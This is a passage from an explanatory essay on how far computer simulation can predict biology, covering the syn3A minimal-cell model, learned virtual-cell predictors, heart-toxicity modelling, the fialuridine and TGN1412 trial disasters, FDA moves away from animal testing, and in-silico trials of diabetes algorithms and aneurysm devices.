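A growing bacterium runs thousands of chemical reactions at once, far too many to compute from the behaviour of electrons. A simulation can still follow the whole cell if it takes the speed of each reaction from laboratory measurements. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated one complete cycle of growth and division this way in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026).

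Their subject, JCVI-syn3A, is about as simple as a free-living cell can be. Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by removing genes from a natural bacterium until only 493 remained. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has nearly ten times as many. Syn3A's DNA is a single ring of 543,000 base pairs (the letters of the genetic code). In a rich broth, the cell divides about every 105 minutes.

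### How the parts fit together

The program treats each protein and RNA molecule (a working copy of a gene) as a particle on a grid with points 10 nanometres apart. It represents DNA as a chain of beads, each standing for ten base pairs. It tracks sugars and other small molecules only as concentrations, and doesn't track individual atoms.

Reactions between the large molecules happen at random. If a molecule reacts at a rate k, its chance of reacting in a short time Δt is about kΔt. An RNA molecule with a half-life of two minutes has a k of ln(2)/120 per second, so it has a 0.6% chance of breaking down in any given second. The computer draws a random number to decide whether it does. Randomness matters because a cell may hold only one RNA copy of a gene, or none, and no cell can hold an average of 0.3 copies.

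Small molecules are so numerous that chance hardly affects them. An earlier version of the model took in about 15,000 glucose molecules a second, according to Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*. For these the program solves ordinary equations, in which a concentration c changes as

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \text{production} - \text{consumption}$$

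The separate calculations pass their results to each other throughout the run. When a ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, finishes an enzyme, the enzyme speeds up its reaction. That reaction may supply building blocks for DNA, and if they run short, DNA copying slows down. New fats and membrane proteins add to the cell's surface, so the program moves the boundary outwards and the chromosome spreads into the extra space. The chromosome's position determines where new RNA appears.

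The chromosome was the hardest part to compute. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that it nearly doubled the running time until the team gave it its own graphics processor. Even so, simulating the motion of the chromosome's beads continuously takes too much computing. In a later version of the chromosome model, described in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026), the beads move for only about 28 milliseconds of each simulated minute during the first hour of growth. Rules for advancing the DNA copying and reshaping the chain replace the rest of the motion.

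### Measurements put in and measurements matched

The simulation relies on a great deal of laboratory work. For the 2022 version, electron microscopy of frozen cells gave the outline of a cell and the positions of its 503 ribosomes, and other experiments gave the number of copies of most proteins. The team took most reaction rates from related organisms, because nobody had measured them in syn3A, and estimated the starting concentrations of small molecules largely from *E. coli*. For the 2026 version, microscope images of dividing cells also constrained how the simulated cell changes shape.

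Thornburg and colleagues raised the counts of three enzymes above their measured values. Experiments had found 227 copies of one that helps break down sugar. They raised this to 775, equivalent to its concentration in *E. coli*, so that the reaction's rates would better fit its known chemistry. The other two had been limiting the production of membrane fats. They had reasons to think that the measurements had missed some copies of these two, but fat production also helps determine how soon the simulated cell divides.

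Over 50 runs of the 2026 model, the simulated cell's average division time was within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes. The simulation also matched the measured lifetimes of RNA, the number of ribosomes and the proportions of different stretches of DNA. This agreement is impressive for a model with so many parts, but not all of it counts as validation, because Yates reports that the team repeatedly compared the simulation with experiments and refined it. Another match, the time taken to copy the chromosome, follows almost directly from the input. Two copying machines, each moving at the assumed 100 base pairs a second, need 45 minutes to get round the chromosome, and the simulated cell takes about 45 minutes.

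The 2022 version shows that matching the division time alone proves little. It divided after 97 minutes on average, which is also close to 105, but in most of its cells the new chromosomes began copying themselves again before the cell divided, and the average cell ended with 2.8 chromosomes' worth of DNA. The 2026 cell copies its DNA once, in the first 50 minutes. In 2022 the team's laboratory measurements found more than three copies of the point where DNA copying starts for each copy of the point where it ends. A later measurement by a different method gave a ratio of about 1.2, and the new model gives 1.28. The two models copy DNA very differently but divide at nearly the right time because in both, the cell divides when its surface has doubled.

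### Slower than the cell

One run takes four to six days on two graphics processors, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*. The real cell takes 1.75 hours, so the simulation is 55 to 82 times slower and the speed ratio R is between 0.012 and 0.018. The 2022 version took about four hours to simulate a two-hour cycle, but it treated the cell as a well-stirred liquid in which any molecule can meet any other immediately.

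Watching a real syn3A cell is therefore the better way to learn when it will divide. The simulation is useful because it records everything in the same cell at the same time, which no instrument can do. In the simulated cells, about 55% of the ribosomes are building proteins at any moment, and around a hundred ribosome parts are held up by a missing piece. The 2022 model also tracked energy, and showed that the cell uses about twice as much to pump nutrients in as to prepare amino acids for its ribosomes.

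The 2026 runs also tracked how molecules are split between the two daughter cells. The split looks close to a coin toss for each molecule. With 100 copies of a protein, each daughter usually gets between 40 and 60. With four copies, there is a one in eight chance that one daughter gets none. Genetically identical cells can therefore start life with different numbers of the same molecules.

A simulation can also suggest experiments. In 2022, 33 of 207 simulated cells ran out of a molecule they need to take in sugar, and stopped growing. When the team added back a gene that the designers of the minimal cell had removed, these cells recovered. A laboratory can test this prediction by making the same change to real cells. Until someone does, the failures could equally be due to errors in the model's reaction rates. The team left these cells out when it calculated the 97-minute average.

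### Genes nobody understands

Syn3A was a good choice because biologists know a lot about it, but they don't know what all its genes do. In 2022 the function of 87 of its 452 protein-coding genes was still unclear. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* has evidence for 98% of the enzyme reactions in its map of the cell's chemistry, but also lists 30 essential genes whose role is unclear. The simulation makes proteins from such genes even though the proteins' functions are unclear. The team used placeholders for some of them, as CLÉiRIGh (2026) notes in *‘Virtual cell’ captures most-basic process of life*.

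The minimal cell shows how such gaps can make a design fail. The designers first tried to work out on a computer which genes a cell needs, and "every one of our designs failed," the geneticist Craig Venter said in Science News' *Scientists build minimum-genome bacterium*. They had left out genes of unknown function, which made up about 32% of what the cell required. The version that lived, syn3.0, still didn't divide normally. JCVI, the Venter institute, reports that restoring seven genes fixed this, and that nobody had known what five of them did. A simulation built only from genes of known function would not have shown that those five mattered.

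Progress since then has been steady but slow. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, say that biologists still don't know the function of about 15% of its genes. By comparing the protein sequences and AlphaFold's predicted structures with those of known proteins, they suggested functions for about a quarter of these genes. More intelligence would probably help with this kind of work, since much of the evidence is already in databases. But the results are only suggestions. For example, one protein might carry either sugars or building blocks for DNA and RNA into the cell, and it would take an experiment to find out which.

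A model can also reproduce the right behaviour with a mechanism missing, if the modellers put something else in its place. In the 2026 simulation, the two copies of the chromosome didn't separate, so the team added an artificial force of about 12 piconewtons to push them apart. The simulated cell then divided on time, and someone checking only the division time couldn't have known that real cells have no such force.

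Maytin and colleagues went back to find out what the force had replaced. Bacteria have ring-shaped protein complexes, called SMC complexes, that pull DNA into loops. If N complexes each reel in DNA at speed v and stay attached for a time τ, the share of a chromosome of length L that they gather into loops is roughly

$$\frac{Nv\tau}{L}$$

In simulations with different values of N, v and τ, the two chromosomes usually separated without any artificial force when this number was above 1. The original model had 50 complexes, each reeling in 500 base pairs a second but staying attached for only 4 seconds, which gives 0.18. Measurements in other bacteria suggest that the complexes stay attached for a minute or more. The original model had needed the artificial force because its attachment time was too short.

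This is a good simulation result, but it isn't yet a settled explanation, because the new model has trouble matching other observations. It matches laboratory maps of which parts of the DNA touch each other only if the complexes stay attached for about 2,500 seconds, far longer than anyone has measured. It also needs a step that temporarily triples the thickness of the DNA to stop the chromosome from shrinking into a clump. Maytin and colleagues suggest that the thicker DNA may be making up for electrical repulsion, which the model leaves out, so removing one artificial ingredient may have revealed the need for another.

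### Many settings, one result

The same difficulty arises even when a model contains every relevant mechanism. Suppose a cell makes s molecules of a protein per hour and breaks them down at an hourly rate of d times the amount present. The amount settles at s/d, so a measurement of 10 molecules fits both s = 10 with d = 1 and s = 100 with d = 10. If a drug then stops production, half the protein is gone after 42 minutes with the first pair of values and after about four minutes with the second. Two models can therefore give the same result for the untreated cell while their predictions of how quickly the protein disappears after the drug differ tenfold.

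Large models have many such trade-offs. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues demonstrate them in *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), using a detailed model of the 40-minute cycle that drives cell division in early frog embryos. The model has 13 adjustable numbers. They varied two of them, the rates at which the cell makes and destroys a key protein, and tested whether adjusting the other 11 could keep the cycle at the right length. It could for about 85% of the combinations of the two rates, so one can infer almost nothing about those rates from the length of the cycle. When they replaced part of the network with a single curve measured in the laboratory, which left three adjustable numbers, only about 2% of the combinations fitted.

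The small model had more data, which might explain why it did better. Gelens and colleagues argue that fitting the detailed model to the same curve wouldn't help much, because many settings of its 11 parameters would reproduce the curve. They seem right about the parameters. But the small model's measured curve holds for normal cells, and a drug that blocks one of the proteins behind the curve would change it. To predict the drug's effect, someone would have to measure the curve again or return to the detailed model.

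Systems biologists call a model "sloppy" when its behavior depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* found this pattern in all 17 models it examined. Sloppiness can even make prediction easier, because a result that depends only on the ratio of two parameters can be predicted without knowing either one separately. It becomes a problem when a new drug or mutation makes a neglected combination important.

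Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) shows that in some sloppy models the data fix every parameter, and that well-chosen experiments can help. In the example above, stopping production once and timing the decline would give d, and then s. But according to *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016), a model may no longer fit at all once it has to match data from experiments chosen this way. A likely reason is that new experiments reveal mechanisms that the modellers had been able to ignore.

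A careful modeller would run the planned intervention with many parameter sets that all fit the existing data. If the predictions agree, the uncertainty doesn't matter for that question. If they disagree, the differences show which experiment to do next. This takes a lot of computing for the whole syn3A model. The 50 published runs took about 15,000 hours of processor time, or 300 hours each. Trying three values for each of ten uncertain parameters, in every combination, would take 59,049 runs and nearly 18 million hours. Gelens and colleagues think whole-cell models are at an early stage rather than hopeless, and that most such analysis hasn't been done yet. Cheaper computing and a smarter choice of combinations would help a lot, but neither would reveal a mechanism that all the parameter sets leave out.

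### Learned virtual cells

A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody has the reaction rates needed to simulate it the way syn3A was simulated. Most current work on "virtual cells" therefore uses models that learn from experiments. Biologists turn a gene up or down in thousands of cells and count the RNA in each one. From these examples, the model learns to predict how a cell's RNA will change after an intervention that wasn't in its training data.

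Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven such models in *Nature Methods*. Five were foundation models, large networks already trained on RNA from many cells. One test used human leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

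Their simplest serious competitor just added the separate effects. If Δ is the change in the logarithm of an RNA level, the prediction for genes A and B together is

$$\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B$$

so if A doubles the level and B triples it, both together should raise it sixfold. This rule learns nothing from the pairs, and none of the seven models beat it. By construction the rule can't predict cases where two genes have more or less effect together than separately, and these are the cases in which a virtual cell would be most useful. The deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells.

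For single genes missing from the training data, no deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to all the other genes.

Defenders of the models reply that such tests can favor predictions of little or no change. Suppose an intervention changes 20 RNA levels out of 1,000, each by one unit. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 20. A model that predicts all 20 changes exactly, but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 980, scores worse, with an error of about 22. Miller and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025 and reported that deep-learning models do beat uninformative baselines when the scoring gives more weight to the genes that respond. The objection is fair, and it matters to anyone who wants to know which genes respond. But it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the additive rule is far more informative than those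 baselines.

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set up a public contest similar to the one for protein structures. For its Virtual Cell Challenge, it silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in human stem cells. Entrants received the results for 150 genes, could check their progress on 50 more, and had to predict the last 100. This tested the models on new genes, but in only one type of cell. Scoring was harder than for proteins, where the answer is a single shape. The organisers combined three measures: whether a model identified the genes that responded, whether its prediction was closer to the effect of the correct intervention than to the effects of the others, and how large its average error was. No measure could score below zero, so a team already at zero for average error could exaggerate its predictions to try to raise the other two scores without losing points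 for the larger error.

Many researchers think that the field lacks suitable data more than it lacks better networks, and the *Nature Methods* comparison supports them. Training on RNA from undisturbed cells improved predictions only slightly. Training on earlier experiments that had disturbed the genes helped more, even when those experiments used a different type of cell. This makes sense, because undisturbed cells show which RNA levels rise and fall together, but not which gene causes the change.

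Collecting enough of the right data is a large task. Human cells have about 200 million possible pairs of genes, before anyone varies the type of cell, the dose or the time of measurement. Because counting a cell's RNA kills it, the data never include the same cell before and after treatment. Laboratories can test thousands of genes in parallel, so they can collect much of this data quickly. But if a model is trained on snapshots from the first few days after a treatment, its data don't cover what the cells do months later.

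## Predicting whether a drug is toxic

Heart rhythm is the most favourable case for simulation in drug safety, because a drug can disturb it within a few beats and biologists know how this happens. By contrast, in the trials of fialuridine in 1993 and TGN1412 in 2006, nobody understood the danger until people had been badly hurt.

### How a blocked channel disturbs the heartbeat

With each heartbeat, the voltage across a heart cell's membrane rises sharply and then falls. Sodium ions entering through channels in the membrane raise it, calcium ions entering keep it high for a fraction of a second, and potassium ions leaving bring it down. Much of the potassium leaves through a channel called hERG. If a drug blocks hERG, the voltage takes longer to fall, and an electrocardiogram shows a longer "QT interval". If the voltage starts to rise again before it has finished falling, this can set off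 torsade de pointes, a rare arrhythmia that can kill.

Clinical trials are a poor way to find such a rare effect. If a drug causes torsade in 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Since 2005 regulators have therefore required companies to assess the risk for almost all new drugs, mainly by measuring hERG block and the QT interval. These measurements catch the dangerous drugs but also flag many harmless ones. Verapamil, for example, has no established link to torsade. It blocks hERG, but it also blocks the calcium channel, which partly offsets the effect.

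A simulation can take several channels into account at once. In the laboratory, researchers measure how much of each channel's current a drug blocks at different concentrations. If D is the concentration and IC₅₀ the concentration that blocks half the current, the share of the current that remains is

$$\frac{1}{1+(D/\mathrm{IC}_{50})^h}$$

where h describes how steeply the block increases. The program multiplies each current by its share and then computes the voltage V from

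$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -(I_{\text{Na}} + I_{\text{Ca}} + I_{\text{K}} + \dots)$$

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. A common rule of thumb asks for an IC₅₀ for hERG at least 30 times the highest concentration of free drug in a patient's blood. With h at 1, a drug exactly at that limit blocks 3% of the current at that concentration, and 77% at 100 times as much.

### A population of simulated heart cells

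Passini, Britton and colleagues (2017), in *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models*, tested 62 drugs on simulated human heart cells. They began with a standard heart-cell model based on data from more than 140 human hearts, and made variants by setting nine of its currents between zero and twice their normal strength. They kept the 1,213 variants whose heartbeat matched recordings from healthy human hearts. They then simulated 150 beats, or two and a half minutes, at up to 100 times the highest normal concentration of each drug. If any cell failed to recover properly after a beat, they classed the drug as risky.

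This rule was right for 55 of the 62 drugs, or 89%. It wrongly flagged two drugs, both only at the highest concentration, and missed five. All five belong to groups for which the evidence of torsade is weak or limited to special circumstances, such as an overdose. With only the standard cell, the rule was right for 48% of the drugs. The cells that failed had weak potassium currents and strong calcium currents, a pattern also seen in heart failure, so the simulation gives some idea of which patients are most at risk.

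Passini and colleagues compare their model's 89% accuracy with 75% for tests on isolated rabbit hearts. The rabbit figure comes from a separate study of 64 drugs, so the two percentages don't come from the same test. The 62 drugs in the simulation study all had known effects on heart channels, and the model can only show harm of that kind. Its predictions were checked against reports of torsade in patients, so the check depended on people having already waited for those cases to appear.

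The inputs can be very uncertain too. Amiodarone, a heart drug, binds to proteins in the blood, and only the unbound part can block channels. Published estimates of the bound share range from 95.6% to 99.98%. The unbound share could therefore be anywhere from 0.02% to 4.4%, a 220-fold range in the concentration to simulate.

### CiPA

The Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), which regulators, companies and academics launched in 2013, set up a stricter test. Its experts sorted 28 drugs into high, intermediate and low risk groups. Modellers used 12 drugs to adjust the heart-cell model and choose the cut-offs between the groups. They then fixed the model, the cut-offs and the standards for success before applying the model to the other 16.

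*Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) tests the model on two sets of laboratory measurements, one made by hand and one partly automated. Given one low-risk drug and one from the two higher-risk groups, the model ranked them correctly 89% of the time with the manual data and 98% with the partly automated data, compared with 50% for guessing.

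The model's worst mistakes depended on which measurements it used. With the manual data, it rated metoprolol, a low-risk drug, as intermediate. With the other data, it got metoprolol right but misjudged disopyramide and domperidone, which it had classed correctly with the manual data. Li and colleagues traced the differences to how strongly the drugs blocked the sodium or calcium channels in each laboratory's measurements, so better measurements would probably have helped more than better equations.

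Because the model was frozen, this test is much better evidence than most of its kind. But it covered only 16 drugs, and doctors already had experience with all of them, so it is little evidence of how well the model would handle a drug that disturbs the heart in a new way.

Regulators have been cautious about CiPA. Since 2022, international guidance has included its methods as optional follow-up tests. A 2026 review, *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, found no published case in which CiPA data decided whether a drug was approved. *Toward Standardized Methodologies for Drug-Induced Proarrhythmia Classification* (Costi, Ferrero and Rodriguez Matas, 2026) still describes CiPA as a proposed framework under evaluation.

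Companies can already save some time with simpler evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, explains in *Streamlining analysis of ion channel in vitro assays data* that good hERG measurements, combined with electrocardiograms from early trials, can let a company skip a separate clinical study of the QT interval. Most of the saving comes from a quick laboratory test and from trials the company had to run anyway.

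Drugs can also damage the heart without first disturbing its rhythm. In *Regulatory Considerations for Use of New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, Pomeroy (2026), an FDA cardiology reviewer giving a personal view, says the field lacks laboratory tests that explain non-electrical heart damage. Without these tests, modellers have much less to put into a simulation.

### Fialuridine

Fialuridine was a promising treatment for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. It resembles one of the building blocks of DNA and stops the virus from multiplying. Fifteen patients began a planned six-month course in 1993. For eight weeks, virus levels fell and side effects were few, but by week 13 the investigators had stopped the trial. According to Peltz and Glenn, in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, seven patients suffered liver failure. Five of them died, and the other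 two survived with transplants.

The review *TGN1412* recounts that the drug had looked safe for the liver in mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks, even at a hundred times the human dose. Four earlier trials in people had also found no toxicity, but those patients had taken the drug for only two to four weeks.

Researchers later traced the harm to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and fialuridine interferes with the enzyme that copies it. The drug enters human mitochondria through a transporter called hENT1, which rodent mitochondria lack. This may explain why the drug didn't harm mice and rats. Peltz and Glenn showed that mice whose livers had been rebuilt with human cells do develop liver failure on the drug.

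The mechanism also helps explain the delay. Suppose the drug makes a liver cell lose half its remaining mitochondrial DNA every four weeks, and the cell fails when only a fifth of the original amount is left. The cell would then fail after about nine weeks. A four-week trial would end with half the DNA still there and the patient apparently well.

A simulation of the liver built in 1992 would almost certainly have left out the transporter that carries fialuridine into mitochondria. Without it, the simulated liver would have stayed healthy however long the simulation ran. Fitting the model to the animal results would have made its builders more confident in the wrong answer. A learned predictor would also have had little relevant data to learn from, since *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* calls fialuridine unique in this field and the clearest example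 of a drug that injures the liver by directly poisoning mitochondria.

### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in a trial received TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. They began to fall ill within minutes, and within 12 to 16 hours all six were in intensive care with a cytokine storm, a flood of the signals immune cells use to cause inflammation. Several had organ failure, but all six survived.

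The antibody switches on T cells, a type of immune cell, through a protein on their surface called CD28. In rodents, this mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system. Monkeys had received up to 500 times the planned human dose without ill effects.

Investigators soon ruled out contamination. Some researchers then suspected that the antibody binds monkey CD28 more weakly, but *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that the protein turned out to be the same in both species. In *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008), Waibler, Sender and colleagues added the antibody to T cells in a dish. Human cells responded strongly and released inflammatory signals, while cells from cynomolgus monkeys did not respond. In 2010 researchers identified the cells probably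 responsible, effector memory T cells, which carry CD28 in humans but not in these monkeys.

Nobody knew about that difference in 2006. A simulation built then could have represented the antibody, its target and the strength of binding correctly and still predicted a mild response, if its builders had checked it against data from monkeys. If it had predicted a cytokine storm, they would probably have changed it to match the monkey data.

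### Could better reasoning have given a warning?

Some evidence that fialuridine might be toxic was already available. A drug that interferes with the copying of viral DNA might also interfere with the copying of human DNA, including mitochondrial DNA. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that 67 earlier patients had taken the drug for two to four weeks without apparent liver damage, but within six months three had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. Researchers later reinterpreted these deaths as possible delayed toxicity.

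But people with hepatitis B sometimes die of liver disease anyway. If one such death would be normal in a group of 67, three or more would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Three deaths were therefore suspicious but not conclusive, and they could have served as a warning only if they came to light before the longer trial was well under way. The animal results would have reassured a careful reasoner who didn't know about the transporter, because animals have mitochondria too, and theirs had shown no injury at far higher doses.

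The argument that a warning was missed is stronger for TGN1412. *Living in LALA land?* points out that scientists already knew molecules of this type could make T cells release inflammatory signals, and that the developers had chosen this one for its unusually powerful effect. But there was also evidence that the drug was safe, because its target seemed identical in monkeys and humans and there was a 500-fold margin of safety.

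The right experiment on human cells could have revealed the danger within days. The FDA says the disaster led to tests on human blood and immune cells that can now predict such reactions. But one of the studies it cites, by Vessillier and colleagues (2015), found that the tests using whole blood are poor at predicting this particular reaction. Someone who had thought to test for it in 2006 might therefore have used whole blood and missed the danger.

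In both cases, better reasoning could more plausibly have led investigators to suspect toxicity than to predict it. For TGN1412, suspicion would have been enough to prevent most of the harm. The six men received the drug at about the same time. If the investigators had waited a day between volunteers, the trial would have taken five days longer and probably injured one man instead of six. For fialuridine, the equivalent precaution was to follow the short-course patients for six months before giving anyone a longer course, so acting on the suspicion would have meant more waiting.

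An imaginative enough reasoner can find a plausible way for almost any drug to do harm, and acting on every such worry would hold up many safe drugs, as the hERG rule already does. An AI would help most if it could tell which worries are worth testing. Two famous disasters can't show whether an AI could do this, because everyone now knows which clues mattered.

### Liver injury from new drugs

Drugs can injure the liver in many ways. *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction* lists several that involve mitochondria. A drug may make their membranes leak, disrupt their energy production, stop them from burning fat or deplete their DNA. A model that covers one of these mechanisms may miss the others, so success with one group of drugs doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

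The most prominent result in FDA's plans comes from a physical test using a Liver-Chip, a small device in which human liver cells live in flowing fluid. The chip identified 87% of a set of drugs that had injured patients' livers. This is encouraging, but the chip missed about one in eight. The figure also doesn't measure how often such a chip would flag a safe drug, which matters because even a test that flagged every drug would catch all the harmful ones.

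Testing on human cells doesn't remove the delay either. In *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl)*, the damage fialuridine did to liver cells in a gel depended on the length of exposure as well as the dose. A chip can avoid the differences between species, but if an injury takes weeks to build up, researchers still have to keep the cells alive and wait, or find an early sign of the damage. Falling levels of mitochondrial DNA might have been an early sign for fialuridine, but only to someone who already suspected the mechanism.

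A computer model of the liver could in principle skip those weeks. To show that it does, its builders would have to freeze the model before testing it on drugs that were not used to build it, as CiPA did for the heart. Some of those drugs would also need to injure the liver in unfamiliar ways. Otherwise the model could score well just because the test drugs resemble known toxic ones, much as the protein models did with familiar ligands.

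### FDA's plan to reduce animal testing

In April 2025 the agency published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which aims to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years. It starts with antibodies and gives computation several jobs:

- calculating how a drug spreads through the body and how fast it disappears, to help choose the first human dose;
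- predicting from an antibody's sequence whether patients' immune systems will attack it;
- simulating how a drug affects networks of biological processes, such as inflammation;
- searching databases of human proteins for ones the drug might bind by accident.

The plan presents these methods as additions to or replacements for animal studies, usually in combination with tests on human cells. It argues that animals are poor models because over 90% of drugs that appear safe and effective in animals are never approved. That figure is weaker support than it looks, because it includes drugs that were safe but didn't work and leaves out toxic compounds that were stopped by animal tests before they reached people. It also doesn't show that computer models would have predicted toxicity better.

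A year later, FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reported on progress. In December 2025 the agency proposed dropping six-month monkey studies for many antibodies if a three-month study and a review of all the other evidence raise no concerns. The study could be half as long mostly because regulators judged that the last three months rarely added much. Computation may contribute to the review but isn't required. The agency also approved its first AI tool for drug development, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in clinical trials. The tool doesn't predict toxicity, because the biopsies come from patients who have already taken the drug.

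The same report says that validated alternatives to animals exist for some harms, such as allergic skin reactions and mutations caused by impurities. None yet exist for chronic toxicity or for harm to a developing fetus, which are among the harms that take longest to observe.

The legal obstacles are shrinking faster than the scientific ones. A 2022 law allowed companies to use computer models to support a request for human trials. In September 2026, the FDA replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout the relevant rules and published 25 examples of alternative methods in use (FDA, 2026). The new rule doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence.

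The 2025 plan also suggests an experiment to measure how much waiting time computation can replace. New drugs would be randomly assigned to three or six months of animal testing, with or without AI predictions. If three months with AI caught as many harms as six months without it, and three months alone caught fewer, the predictions would have made up for the three months of missing testing. The experiment would still need to track the drugs' effects in people, because a harm like fialuridine's might not appear in animals.

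## Simulated patients in medical trials

In January 2008, 17 years before its plan to reduce animal testing, the FDA accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials, but only for testing the algorithms that control an artificial pancreas. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In the artificial pancreas engineers were developing, a sensor measures glucose under the skin, an algorithm chooses a dose and a pump delivers the insulin. Too much insulin can kill, so an algorithm needs some evidence of safety before anyone tries it on a patient.

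### The diabetes simulator

The universities of Virginia and Padova built the simulator, known as UVA/Padova. It tracks the amount of glucose in the blood, $G_p$, and in slower-reacting tissues such as muscle, $G_t$:

$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = P + F - B - E - k_1G_p + k_2G_t$$

$$\frac{dG_t}{dt} = k_1G_p - k_2G_t - U$$

P is the liver's output of glucose, F the glucose arriving from food, B the steady use by the brain and red blood cells, and E the loss through the kidneys, which begins only above a certain glucose level. The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ describe glucose moving between blood and tissue. U is the tissues' use of glucose, which depends on insulin.

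Insulin acts with a delay. If I is its level in the blood and $I_b$ the usual level, its effect on the tissues, X, follows

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = p\,(I - I_b - X)$$

With p at 0.03 per minute, for example, half the effect of a change in insulin arrives after 23 minutes. A similarly delayed signal lowers the liver's glucose output, and insulin from a pump also takes time to get from the skin to the blood. An algorithm can therefore keep adding insulin before earlier doses have acted. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports a simulation in which a standard type of controller did this and drove glucose too low a few hours after meals, as the same type had done in real patients.

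A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's 26 adjustable parameters. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. The underlying data came from 204 healthy people, according to a doctoral thesis by Visentin. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the builders kept the variation between those people and shifted some averages to represent diabetes. They then made the virtual children more sensitive to insulin than the adults, and the adolescents less sensitive than the adults.

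The simulator covers 24 hours of automatic control in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so the speed ratio R is above 43,000. It can also run tests that nobody could run on people. In one, a faulty pump emptied its 300-unit reservoir at full speed. Glucose in a virtual patient with high insulin sensitivity fell from 110 to 70 milligrams per decilitre, the bottom of the target range, in 37.5 minutes. The same fall took over two hours in a patient with low sensitivity.

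In April 2008 the FDA allowed a human trial of a new algorithm based entirely on simulated tests. This saved the time that animal trials would have taken. Colmegna, Toffanin and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Recent Advances in Computer Simulation for Diabetes Treatment and Care* that getting from first design to human testing takes months instead of years. Two of them work at the universities that built the simulator, but the estimate is plausible because an engineer can change an algorithm and retest it on all 300 simulated patients the same day.

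Human trials continued as before. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials, "not a substitute" for them. One later trial of an automatic system followed 168 patients for six months. A computer could simulate six months for one virtual patient in about six minutes, but the trial was still needed because the virtual patients differed from real ones in important ways.

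The 2008 version underestimated how often glucose falls too low, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. Its builders had checked it against adults with moderately low glucose. Experiments on patients had shown that insulin's effect grows stronger when glucose falls below a certain level, which pushes glucose down further, and the builders added this in 2013. Until 2017, the virtual patients also responded identically to the same meal at breakfast and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Kovatchev and colleagues knew of this gap in 2009, but nobody had measured how the response changes during the day well enough to include it.

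The simulator was nevertheless good enough to screen out bad algorithms at least as well as animal tests did, which was all it had to do. Researchers would next test any it missed in a supervised trial. Glucose also responds within hours, so they could find and correct the model's mistakes fairly quickly.

### Blood flow in an aneurysm

Simulated trials of medical devices can start from better-known physics. Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues (2021), in *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights*, studied a treatment for brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. A surgeon places a fine mesh tube, called a flow diverter, across the neck of the bulge. Blood inside the bulge slows and clots, and the bulge should close off over the following months.

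In the FD-PASS trial, researchers took the shapes of 82 real aneurysms from medical scans and placed a virtual device in each. They computed the blood flow over three heartbeats, once with normal and once with high blood pressure, which made 164 virtual patients. They counted a treatment as successful if the average speed of the blood in the aneurysm fell by more than 35%. Treatment succeeded in 82.9% of the patients with normal blood pressure and 67.1% of those with high blood pressure, or 75% overall.

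About half the patients in three earlier human trials had high blood pressure too, so the overall figure is the fairest one to compare. In those trials, 74% of aneurysms had closed after six months, 75% after a median of about eight months and 77% after a year. The agreement is close, but it is weaker evidence than it looks:

- The 35% threshold came from only 12 patients. Two other criteria gave success rates of 78% and 83%, so the choice of threshold isn't critical, though it can move the result by several points.
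- The aneurysms differed in size. They averaged 9 mm across in the simulation, and 18, 15 and 5 mm in the human trials.
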